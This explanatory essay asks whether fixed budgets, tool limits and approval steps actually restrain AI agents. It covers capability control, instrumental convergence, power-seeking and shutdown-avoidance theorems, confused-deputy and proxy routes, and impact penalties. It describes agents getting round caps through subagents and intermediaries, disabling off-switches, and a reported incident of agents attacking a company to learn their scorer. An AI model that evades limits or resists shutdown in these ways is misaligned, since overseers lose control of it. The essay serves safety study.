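# Fixed limits on AI agents' resources, tools and autonomy, and whether they hold

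## What is a hard limit, and when does it bind?

A hard limit is a fixed ceiling on what someone or something may use or do, meant to apply regardless of what the limited party wants. Governments set hard limits on how many soldiers they send abroad and how many officials they employ. Companies that run AI systems set them on the systems' spending, running time and access to other software. It is usually easy to check whether a party has stayed under the ceiling, but much harder to tell whether the ceiling changes what the party achieves, because the party can often get the same work done using people or resources that the ceiling doesn't cover.

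### AI agents and the software around them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act on other systems. Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a reunion dinner for twelve people in Lyon. The model only produces text, so it can't search the web or send an email by itself. Instead, it writes a request for a search. Other software runs the search and returns the results, then the model reads them and writes its next request. This repeats until the dinner is booked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own agents in the same way, saying that the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. A tool here is any outside function the model can request, such as a web search, a calendar or a payment card.

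Engineers call the software around the model a harness. According to Modular's *Agent harnesses*, it keeps a record of the conversation, offers the model its tools, carries out approved actions, returns the results, and determines whether to prompt the model again or stop. This makes it the natural place for a hard limit. If the payment card isn't on the list of tools, the harness won't carry out a request to pay, however well the model justifies it. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* likens the harness to a security checkpoint between the model and everything outside it.

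Companies meter all this in tokens, the units of text (a short word, or a piece of a longer one) that a language model reads and writes. Reading the menus of ten restaurants takes a lot of tokens. The agent might give that work to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts or builds to do part of its work. It could assign one subagent to each restaurant to report back on whether the vegetarians can get a proper meal there. Each subagent runs its own loop and uses tokens of its own.

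### Four kinds of ceiling

Ceilings on resources cover money, time, tokens and computing power. A research grant that has to last three years is a human example. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, documents a sample AI agent limited to a set cost, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes. The run stops when it crosses any of these limits, with a message identifying which one. Training a model is a much larger job than running an agent, and the computing power it uses is usually measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The total for a training run is called the model's training compute.

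A personnel ceiling limits how many people may take part. In the 1980s the United States kept to a limit of 55 military trainers in El Salvador. The equivalent for AI is a ceiling on the number of agents, as when a harness blocks a sixth subagent from starting while five are running.

Ceilings on tools and access determine what a person or agent can reach. A nurse may work a whole night shift without the key to the opioid cabinet. Google Cloud describes harnesses that let a model call only authorised APIs (the connections through which programs use one another) and open only data that the user has permission to see. Access is often wider than the job requires. The dinner agent needs an email account to write to restaurants, and the same account might hold ten years of private correspondence. An agent's scope is the set of systems, data and actions that its task authorises. A harness that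 enforces limits on access does not necessarily keep the agent within that scope.

The remaining kind of ceiling is on autonomy, meaning what a person or agent may do without approval. A loan officer can prepare a large loan but may still need a second signature to grant it. Similarly, the dinner agent can draft the booking message, but the harness holds it until a person clicks "approve".

Real limits often combine these kinds. For example, a payment card with a €200 cap gives an agent access to money and limits how much it can spend.

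### Hard limits, soft limits and thresholds

Anthropic offers developers two kinds of budget for its agents, one a soft limit and the other a hard one. *Task budgets* describes the soft kind. The developer gives the model a number of tokens for the entire job, including its thinking, its tool calls and their results. The model then receives a running countdown, which it uses to set priorities and to finish gracefully as the budget runs down. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, says in its documentation that this budget is advisory and "does not enforce a hard cap".

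*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to the company's hosted agents, describes a hard limit on spending. Avilla worries that a coding agent could retry a flaky test until morning and the customer would learn of it from the invoice. The developer therefore sets a maximum cost when the session begins. The platform adds up the token cost of every thread (each parallel line of work) in the session, and the session pauses when the total reaches the cap.

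An advisory budget restrains an agent only to the extent that the model follows it. An enforced cap is applied by software outside the model, so it holds whether or not the model would follow it, unless the agent can access that software. A limit is hard or soft for the party under it, and the party that sets it can usually change it. Avilla also explains how a developer can raise, lower or remove the cap on a session, and in Docker's software an agent has no budget until somebody declares one.

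A ceiling also differs from a threshold that only triggers a duty to report, although both are written as numbers in a rule. American banks have to report cash deposits above $10,000 to the government, but a customer can still deposit $50,000. Likewise, if a law requires an AI developer to notify a regulator once a training run passes some number of FLOP, the developer can still continue the run. Such a rule may do good by informing the regulator.

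### Two senses of "bind"

A party can obey a limit without reducing the activity the limit was meant to curb. Suppose a licensing office has 130 employees who each handle 100 applications a year, or 13,000 in total. The legislature thinks the office licenses far too much, so it caps the headcount at 100. The office dismisses 30 people, then brings the same 30 back through a staffing agency. It now has 100 employees on its payroll and still handles 13,000 applications a year.

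A limit binds in the count when the limited quantity stays at or below the ceiling but would have exceeded it without the limit (*q*₁ ≤ *L* < *q*₀, where *L* is the ceiling and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quantities without and with the limit). The licensing office's cap meets this condition, since 100 ≤ 100 < 130. A limit binds in effect when the limited party achieves less of what the limit was supposed to restrain than it would have without the limit (*a*₁ < *a*₀, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the achievements without and with the limit). The office's cap does not bind in effect, because the office handles 13,000 applications with or without it.

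The two conditions can come apart in either direction, as a few variations on the same office show.

| What happens | Payroll | Applications handled | Binds in the count? | Binds in effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 130 | 13,000 | – | – |
| Ceiling of 150 | 130 | 13,000 | No | No |
| Ceiling of 100; 30 agency workers do the rest | 100 | 13,000 | Yes | No |
| Ceiling of 100; new software lets each employee handle 130 | 100 | 13,000 | Yes | No |
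| Ceiling of 100; agency workers count too | 100 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Ceiling of 100; the office defies it and employs 110 | 110 | 11,000 | No | Yes |

The office with agency workers stays within its ceiling because of the counting rule, which defines who or what counts toward a ceiling. This rule counts people on the payroll but not those supplied by the agency. The agency is an intermediary, meaning a person, organisation, program or other AI system through which a limited party acts. A better counting rule would include the agency workers, but it would not affect the office that uses new software, which really does have only 100 people working for it. The office that breaks its ceiling handles fewer applications than either of the offices that comply and find a substitute, so compliance does not prove that a limit works.

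Whether a limit binds in effect also depends on what it was meant to achieve, which is often vague or disputed. If the legislature had only wanted a smaller pension bill, using the staffing agency would have achieved that, and the cap would count as a success. Nobody can observe *a*₀, so any claim about effect also rests on an estimate of what would have happened without the limit. The count needs a counterfactual too, since *q*₀ is a guess, but anyone can read *q*₁ from the payroll. This helps explain why officials and companies mostly report the count.

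The same gap can occur with an AI agent. If the dinner agent has a limit of 100,000 tokens that counts only its own use, and it starts five subagents with 100,000 each, the job can consume 600,000 tokens without the main agent exceeding its limit. Avilla's session cap covers every thread. Docker's run-wide budget covers every agent, although its named budgets cover only the agents that opt in. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) formalizes the principle. It defines an agent's contract as a tuple, *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ), which includes limits on resources and time, the task specification and the success criteria. When an agent delegates, conservation laws keep the budgets it hands out within its own. In the simplest case, an agent with budget *B* that gives its subagents *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on must satisfy *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *B*.

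Across four experiments, Ye and Tan report 90% fewer tokens in iterative workflows, with a variance 525 times lower, and no violations of the conservation laws when agents delegated. These results concern only the resource counts. They also report a measurable trade-off between resources and quality, which suggests that the budgets affected the work itself as well as the counts.

A counting rule of this kind covers only the system that does the counting. If the dinner agent emails a restaurant whose own AI assistant then spends an hour comparing dates and menus, the restaurant pays for those tokens, and they don't count toward the dinner agent's limit. An agent's permission (what it may do directly) can be much narrower than its authority (everything it can bring about, including through others).

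### Where hard limits fit in Bostrom's scheme

The philosopher Nick Bostrom placed hard limits within a wider scheme in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more intelligent than people. In chapter 9, he sorts the ways builders could keep such a system from doing harm into two classes. Capability control restricts what the system can do. Motivation selection tries to prevent bad outcomes "by influencing what the AI wants to do", as the Effective Altruism Forum defines it in its entry *motivation selection method*.

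*Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, summarises several methods of capability control. Boxing minimises the system's contact with the outside world. Stunting limits its abilities or its information, for instance by running it on slow hardware. Tripwires are tests that trigger a shutdown if the system crosses some boundary. Bostrom also counts incentive methods as capability control. These arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest, but they set no hard limit.

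Hard limits on today's agents fit this scheme fairly well. A short list of tools is a mild form of boxing, and a cap on tokens or computing power is a mild form of stunting. Soft limits are closer to motivation selection, because an advisory countdown restrains a model only if training has disposed the model to heed it. The same budget can fall into either category. Bostrom suggests that designers might give a question-answering system the goal of using no more than a fixed number of computational steps. That would be motivation selection, but hardware that cut the system off at the same number would be capability control.

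Bostrom thinks capability control is useful but expects it to fail if builders rely on it alone. A commentary on his chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes his doubts. A boxed system still talks to human gatekeepers, and a clever enough one could persuade them to let it out. A system stunted too little can overcome its handicaps, but one stunted too much is just dumb software. An advanced system might subvert a tripwire in a way nobody had anticipated, or the developers might lose patience with one that keeps halting their project.

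Even if better engineering resolved these doubts about particular methods, Bostrom's main reason for treating capability control as a supplement would remain. People build powerful systems to use them, and a perfectly isolated system is useless. They will eventually let the system act, and a great deal will then depend on its motivations. So capability control is a short-term measure, as *Superintelligence 20*, a later instalment of the reading guide, puts it, and people will at some point have to select their AIs' motivations. *Superintelligence 13* adds that while one project keeps its AI under tight limits, a less careful project may overtake it with an AI under none.

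One reply comes from the reviewer Brian Clegg, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, who thought Bostrom had given too little attention to simply pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The guide itself acknowledges that an AI under control might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one with the right goals, or might at least help people reach a safer position. The second possibility seems the stronger reply, since a temporary measure is valuable if people use the time well.

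Bostrom was also reasoning about superintelligence, and an agent that books dinners is much easier to contain. His argument doesn't show that a token cap on such an agent will fail. It gives the most cause for concern when a limit obstructs a system's aim and the system is skilled enough to find another way to achieve it.

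## Why would an agent work around a ceiling?

An agent has a reason to work around a ceiling whenever having more of what the ceiling limits would let it do its job better or more efficiently. Economists can often measure the strength of that reason, which they call the shadow price of the limit.

### What one more unit is worth

The shadow price of a limit is how much the best achievable result improves when the limit rises by one unit. A tutorial from MIT OpenCourseWare calculates it for a small company that makes slingshot kits and stone shields. The company has ten days for gathering stones, six for smoothing them and five for deliveries, and its best plan earns 160 shekels. With an eleventh day of gathering, the best plan would earn 170, so the shadow price of gathering time is 10 shekels a day. The best plan uses only four of the five delivery days, so a sixth would add nothing, and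 the shadow price of delivery time is zero.

If *V*(*L*) is the best result available under a ceiling *L*, the shadow price is λ = d*V*/d*L*, which mathematicians call the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. It is roughly the most that the company should pay for another day, but only near the present limit. The figure of 10 shekels holds for changes of up to one day either way. If the calculation has already deducted part of the cost of the extra day, such as the gatherer's ordinary wage, λ is the most worth paying on top of that wage, as *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* explains.

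Working around a limit can take an AI agent extra steps, delay its task, or risk somebody noticing and stopping it. If those drawbacks outweigh what the agent would gain by evading the limit, even a perfectly calculating agent will stay under it. The agent also has no reason to evade a limit that is higher than it needs.

### When a cap can be made up for

Suppose an agent has to produce an output of 100 from two inputs that each cost 1 per unit. It uses 100 units of each, for a total cost of 200. Then somebody caps the first input at 50 units. The result depends on how well the second input can replace the first.

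If output is the average of the two inputs, as with petrol from two filling stations, the agent buys 150 of the second and keeps output at 100 for the same cost. If output is the square root of their product, each further unit of the second input helps less than the one before, so the agent needs 200 of it (since √(50 × 200) = 100) and the cost rises to 250. If output is the smaller of the two, as with bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, more of the second input doesn't help, and output falls to 50. The last column below shows what happens if the agent also has a total budget of 200.

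| How the inputs combine | Second input used | Total cost | Output | Output on a budget of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 150 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Square root of the product | 200 | 250 | 100 | 87 |
| Smaller of the two | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Economists call this ease of replacement the elasticity of substitution. It is infinite for the average, one for the square root and zero for the smaller of the two. In every case the agent stays within the cap, but the cap limits what it can achieve only where substitutes are poor or a second limit makes them too expensive.

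Poor substitutes also make a cap more worth evading. With the average, λ is zero, because the agent has already replaced what it lost. With the square root, one more unit of the capped input would replace about four units of the other, which saves 4 and costs 1, so λ is about 3. Removing the cap entirely would save 50, so the agent gains if it can get round the cap for less than that. With the smaller of the two, the agent can't finish the job while the cap holds, however much it spends, so getting round the cap is worth as much as finishing the job.

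The example also treats the formula as fixed, but a capable agent may be able to change it, so a capped input that has no good substitute now may have one later. The agent might find an intermediary who supplies the input, or build a tool that makes it unnecessary, as the licensing office did with its new software.

### Why almost any goal might make resources useful

So far, the agent's only goal has been to finish a particular job. A broader claim, which researchers call instrumental convergence, is that agents with almost any goal would seek more resources, more options and fewer restrictions. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, defines a class of strategies as convergent if it contains the best strategies for most simply describable goals.

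The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so a system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal will usually pick actions that bring in more of them. In his example, a robot whose only goal is to play chess would still resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess afterwards, and would try to break into other machines.

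In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro considers what would happen if designers tried to stop such a system from modifying itself. They could put barriers around its code, but he expects that "it will treat any barriers as problems to solve". If they instead gave it a revulsion to changing itself, he thinks it might build proxy agents to do the computations it can't do itself, or add a new layer of software on top of its own and change only that. He offers no proof, but an agent can get around a headcount in the same ways, by acting through somebody else or building a tool that the rule doesn't mention.

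Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn the argument about resources into a mathematical model. They divide a universe into regions. What the agent can do in each region depends on the resources it puts there, and some actions yield more resources than they use. The agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region, and it always chooses the best feasible strategy. They ask whether the agent will leave alone a region it doesn't care about.

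An agent that doesn't care about a region usually won't leave it alone. Let *u* be the best the agent can do elsewhere without extra resources, and *U* what it could do there with the resources it can gain from the region with no lasting loss. If *U* > *u*, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as *U* > *u* + Δ*u*, where Δ*u* is the most that the region's condition could matter to it.

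In their toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit, permanently ruining it, to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region it is indifferent to. If it values that region, it turns the 0s there into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0.

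The condition with Δ*u* describes a soft limit well. An agent that somewhat dislikes exceeding its budget will keep to it until the gain from exceeding it outweighs the dislike. A hard limit removes the option. This always works in the model, where the agent can only choose among feasible strategies, but a real agent may be able to tamper with whatever enforces the limit.

Some critics of Omohundro reply that trade is useful for most goals too, so intelligent systems would learn to behave well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that the agent in their model would trade, but only while trading brought in more than taking. For an agent under a ceiling, the equivalent of trade is asking for a bigger budget. This is often the easiest way to get one, and an agent with a realistic chance of approval has less reason to try anything else.

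### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The best-known formal result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each state carries a reward. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward possible.

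They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Formally,

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and γ is the weight it gives to future rewards. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. E averages over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move between two states, or stay in either, has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two random draws.

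The proof rests on symmetry. Suppose there is a fork where going left leads to one final state and going right leads to a choice of two. Only the final state matters, and the three states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Left is best in the two where its state gets the 3, and right is best in the other four. More generally, if the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left, swapping the rewards turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

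Turner and colleagues apply this to being switched off. An agent that is shut down can reach no other state, while one that stays on can usually still reach many final states. So for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown if it can. In Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost on the left should go right under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score. One can apply the same reasoning to a ceiling. If the agent has an action that lifts the ceiling, and lifting it would add final states and remove none, then lifting it is optimal for most reward functions.

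The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them fully, and that its policy is optimal. The options also have to match up under a relabelling of states, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy when the environment is irregular. "Most" means most of the ways of reassigning the same rewards among the states, each counted equally. But developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, and they try to choose good ones. The paper's claim that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

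Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he thinks the claim may have limited use for predicting what an agent will do, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, it isn't obvious whether another million tokens or access to a payment card gives an agent more power, since each helps with goals that the other doesn't.

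### Patching one route at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of what can happen when developers see an agent do something they dislike and forbid it. If the agent's best option is *X* and the developers add a penalty *P* meant to rule it out, the new best option may be *X*′, the option most like *X* that doesn't trigger *P*. For example, if an AI told to make people happy gives them heroin and its developers ban heroin, it will probably find another drug or trick that does much the same.

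*Nearest unblocked strategy* lists three preconditions. First, the agent is searching for anything that meets some criterion, so closing one route leads it to another. Second, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the routes. Someone who bans the centre square in noughts and crosses can be sure that no other square is equivalent to it, but nobody can be that sure about a ban in chemistry. Third, the agent doesn't fully understand what its developers value. If it did, they could tell it not to do anything they would object to.

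Human institutions behave the same way. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to one that barely complies with the law's wording, much as the licensing office did with its agency workers.

Yudkowsky concludes that designers should list what an AI may do instead of what it may not. Many hard limits on tools already take this form, but its advantage over a list of bans depends on what is on the list. A tool that looks up train times allows very little else, whereas one that runs any code the agent writes allows most of the range of actions that the list was meant to exclude.

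### Agents that settle for enough

If the trouble comes from agents trying to get as much as possible, perhaps designers should build agents that aim only for enough. Herbert Simon suggested such agents, called satisficers, in 1956. A satisficer that values each paperclip at 1 meets a target of 9 once it is 90% sure of having made ten, because its expected total is then 9.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that satisficers, which aim only for a target level of expected utility, are less safe than they look. A maximiser, which always takes the option with the highest expected utility, does at least as well by the satisficer's own measure as another satisficer would. So if a satisficer can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach its target. A commenter on the post, BruceyB, gave the example of a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips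 that enters a game show. The show starts with a coin toss. If the agent loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, which it can turn down to get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would take the 10, so it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. The satisficer therefore has a reason to turn itself into a maximiser before the show starts.

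Other commenters objected that this depends on how one defines a satisficer. If the agent gets no value from a tenth paperclip, it expects 8.5 whether or not it rewrites itself, so it has no reason to do so. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, with an upper bound on its utility. They eventually agreed that the dispute was mostly about words. Also, a satisficer that can easily reach its target by ordinary means doesn't need to become anything else.

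More worryingly, a satisficer could leave itself unchanged and build a separate maximiser to do the work, which might keep going after meeting the satisficer's target. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call building a powerful sub-agent "a surefire way to satisfice", and subagents create a similar loophole in penalties on an AI's side effects. Some researchers have looked for other designs. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, for instance, studies agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target rather than meet or exceed it.

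### Do these arguments apply to today's agents?

There are good reasons to doubt that they apply directly. A language model learns to predict text and then learns from feedback on its answers and actions. Neither kind of training guarantees that it will maximise anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that if a perfect maximiser would find a way to seize some resources, a sufficiently powerful system that roughly maximises probably would too, if it could work out how. This seems right, but it assumes that the system roughly maximises. They also grant that their model can't show when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way.

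The theorem about optimal policies has the same gap. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to trained systems but don't prove it. Training reinforces what a system did, and the system may never have tried the strategy that would have earned the most reward.

Another objection is that tasks can be bounded. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could consist of many services, an arrangement he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources, and none would need open-ended goals. This removes much of the reason to gather resources without end, but it leaves the reason to get round a particular cap. The agent with the two inputs had a bounded task, since it only needed an output of 100, and in the square-root case it would still have gained by evading the cap, though by at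 most 50. A bounded task therefore limits how much effort evading a cap is worth, and a modest obstacle may be enough to stop the agent.

### A weaker account that needs no drive for resources

An agent may work around a ceiling simply because its training rewarded finished tasks. Suppose a developer has a coding agent attempt a problem 100 times and rewards the attempts whose code passes a set of tests. The problem requires a software package that the agent isn't allowed to install. In 90 attempts, the agent reports this and stops, so it fails the tests. In the other ten, it looks for a workaround, perhaps copying the package from another folder, and eight of these attempts pass. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did in those eight attempts. It never rewards the agent for stopping, even though the developer would have wanted it to stop.

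After enough problems like this, the agent might develop a general habit of treating refusals as bugs to fix. It could do this without valuing resources, planning beyond the task or being a good maximiser. *Nearest unblocked strategy* makes a similar point with a bad early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If someone forbids that move, the program may well start moving its queen to the left edge.

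The two accounts predict different behaviour. If agents have a general drive for resources, an agent with a generous budget should still take a larger one when it can, and keep spare access after it has finished. If they have only learned to finish tasks, they should work around a limit only when it keeps them from a good score, and stop once they have the score. According to an August 2026 interpretation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's agents seem to have attacked the AI company Hugging Face mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked. This fits the second account better, but one incident can't settle the matter, because an agent with a drive for resources might also try to learn how its scorer works. A cleaner test would be to give agents a task they can finish comfortably within their limits, leave a way round those limits open, and see whether they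 use it.

The weaker account is easier to believe and more hopeful, because developers can change what they reward. They could reward an agent that stops at a limit and asks, but not one that passes the tests by working around it. To do this they have to notice the workaround, and an agent that has learned to get past a limit without triggering the harness's checks may also get past the grader.

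## Why does limiting one agent not limit what it can do through others?

An agent that isn't allowed to do something can often get another agent to do it. Suppose agent A isn't allowed to send messages outside its company, but agent B is, and A can make requests of B. If B sends whatever text A gives it, the ban on A changes only who sends the message, and neither agent breaks its rules.

Computer security researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They studied ordinary programs, but many of their results depend only on which programs can reach which others, so those results apply to AI agents too.

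### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes between permission (what a program may do directly) and authority (everything it can bring about). In its example, Alice can read a password file and Bob can't. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although nobody has given him permission.

Agent A's authority to send messages through agent B depends on A's permission to contact B, B's permission to send, and B's behavior. Even if the permissions stay the same, A can have almost any amount of authority, depending on how B behaves.

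| What B does with a request from A | What A can get sent |
|---|---|
| Sends any text to any address | Anything B could send |
| Sends one fixed reminder to one address | Only that reminder |
| Sends only what A may send itself | Nothing |
| Ignores it | Nothing |

Someone who knows only the permissions can still put an upper bound on A's authority. They can draw a dot for every program and resource, and a line between any two if one may contact or use the other. If no chain of lines links A to the message service, A can't get a message sent, however the programs behave. If there is a chain, A may be able to get one sent, and finding out more means studying the programs along it.

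Access between programs can change, because programs can introduce one another. In the systems that Miller and Shapiro favour, a program can gain access to another only by creating that program, by receiving access at its own creation, or by receiving access from a program that already has access to both. They summarise this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of programs with no link between them will therefore stay unconnected.

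A list of permissions can mislead even when everyone follows good practice. Suppose one program, Alice, wants to lend another, Bob, access to a third, Carol, and be able to withdraw it later. As a sensible precaution, Alice gives Bob a forwarder that passes his messages to Carol until Alice turns it off. If a security officer then lists everyone with permission to contact Carol, the list will be accurate, but it will leave out Bob, who can still reach her through the forwarder, just as the licensing office's payroll left out the agency workers.

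### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is one of the best-known rules in computer security. It requires that every program and user have only the privileges needed for the job. Miller and Shapiro point out that "privilege" could mean either permission or authority, and that the difference is enormous. Agent A, which has no permission to send messages, complies if privilege means permission, but if it means authority, A complies only if agent B won't send messages for it.

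How a user asks a program to do something affects how much authority the program needs. For example, two Unix commands copy a file with the same result. The first gives the copying program the names of two files, so the program must be able to open any file the user might name. With the second, the user's command shell opens both files and hands them over, so the program needs access only to those two.

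Least privilege is harder to apply to AI agents than to ordinary software. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues explain why in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a digital identity standards group. Ordinary software follows steps set in advance, whereas an agent works out its steps as it goes, so the privileges it needs keep changing. An agent that pays bills has to be able to move money, which means it could also move that money into a risky investment.

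A program with more authority than its caller can do damage even if no one has tampered with it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. One customer gave it the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

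The customer had no permission to change the billing file. The compiler did, but only so that it could record its statistics, and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the customer give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A capability is a reference that both identifies something and grants access to it, so a customer who can't write to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability to write to it.

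Capabilities make this mistake easier to avoid, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro acknowledge in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. Researchers also took a long time to define the problem precisely. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk developed what they describe as the first formal account of what makes a program free of confused deputy attacks.

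An AI agent that takes requests in plain text is in much the same position as the compiler, because a request can name a file or an account without carrying any permission to use it. So B can end up sending A's messages just by trying to be helpful, even if the two aren't colluding.

### What else has to be restricted

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered how much someone would have to restrict another person's program to run it on private data without the program's owner learning the data. His simplest rule is total isolation, meaning the program may not call any other program. This would work, but he thought it quite impractical because programs depend on the operating system for so much.

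His second rule, which he called transitivity, lets a confined program call another program if the other program is trusted or also confined. "Trusted" means the customer believes the program won't leak the data or help others leak it. The equivalent rule for A is that everything it can call must be either unable to send messages or trusted not to send them on A's behalf.

Miller and colleagues argue that a program can pass a capability to another program only if it has access to that program, so designers can avoid connecting it to programs they don't trust. They were answering later critics, who claimed that capability systems couldn't confine anything because a program could always pass its capabilities on. Many capability systems also handle data and capabilities separately, so two programs can exchange data without exchanging access.

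This separation can keep A from acquiring permission to send messages, but it can't keep B from sending them for A, because a request is just data. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (2026), Karp points out that people who may not delegate a permission "can always proxy requests". Once A can make requests of B, what A can do through B depends on what B may do and how it responds.

So if a ban on A's messages is to limit A's authority, designers have to consider several things besides A's own permissions:

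- which programs A can contact, directly or through others
- what those programs may do, and what they will do at A's request
- which permissions A can give to the programs it starts
- who can give A new permissions later

Designers don't need to restrict all of these completely. If none of the programs A can contact can send messages, it doesn't matter how helpful they are. If B reliably refuses to send messages for A, the two can safely talk about other things. But each restriction may also stop A from doing useful work, and Lampson accepted that some programs that work unconfined won't work when confined. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so these measures cover only the channels that the designers know about.

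### Limiting effects instead

Impact penalties reduce an agent's reward when its actions change the world too much, rather than restricting what it may use or contact. They aren't a hard limit, since an agent can accept the penalty if the gain is big enough. But a good measure of impact would include whatever the agent did through others, and designers wouldn't have to list its intermediaries in advance.

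The best-known version is attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. They worry that designers will give an agent slightly the wrong reward and that it will do something irreversible before anyone can correct it. A factory robot might break expensive equipment, for example. So they penalise an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The agent's adjusted reward is

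*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*),

where

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| and SCALE(*s*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action the agent is considering, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. *R* is the reward the designers wrote for the task. They also supply auxiliary rewards, numbered by *i*, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total auxiliary reward *i*, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect if it took action *a* now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Σᵢ sums over the auxiliary rewards. Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty independent of the units of reward, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task reward.

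Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and the agent could expect 10 of each if it did nothing now. An action that earns a task reward of 1 would change these to 13 and 8. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5, and the scale is 10 + 10 = 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the adjusted reward is 1 − 0.67 × 5/20, or about 0.83.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent facing shutdown could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on would raise every *Q*ᵢ. Counting gains also discourages an agent from collecting resources it doesn't need.

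Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent might, for example, push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out. They chose the auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

However, the basic version failed a test with an off-switch. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch on the first step then brings a penalty of only 1 before scaling, because an agent that waited could still disable it on the second. Comparing the action with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the test's discount factor γ of 0.996. One suggested fix is to compare forecasts several steps ahead instead of one.

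### Armstrong's subagent problem

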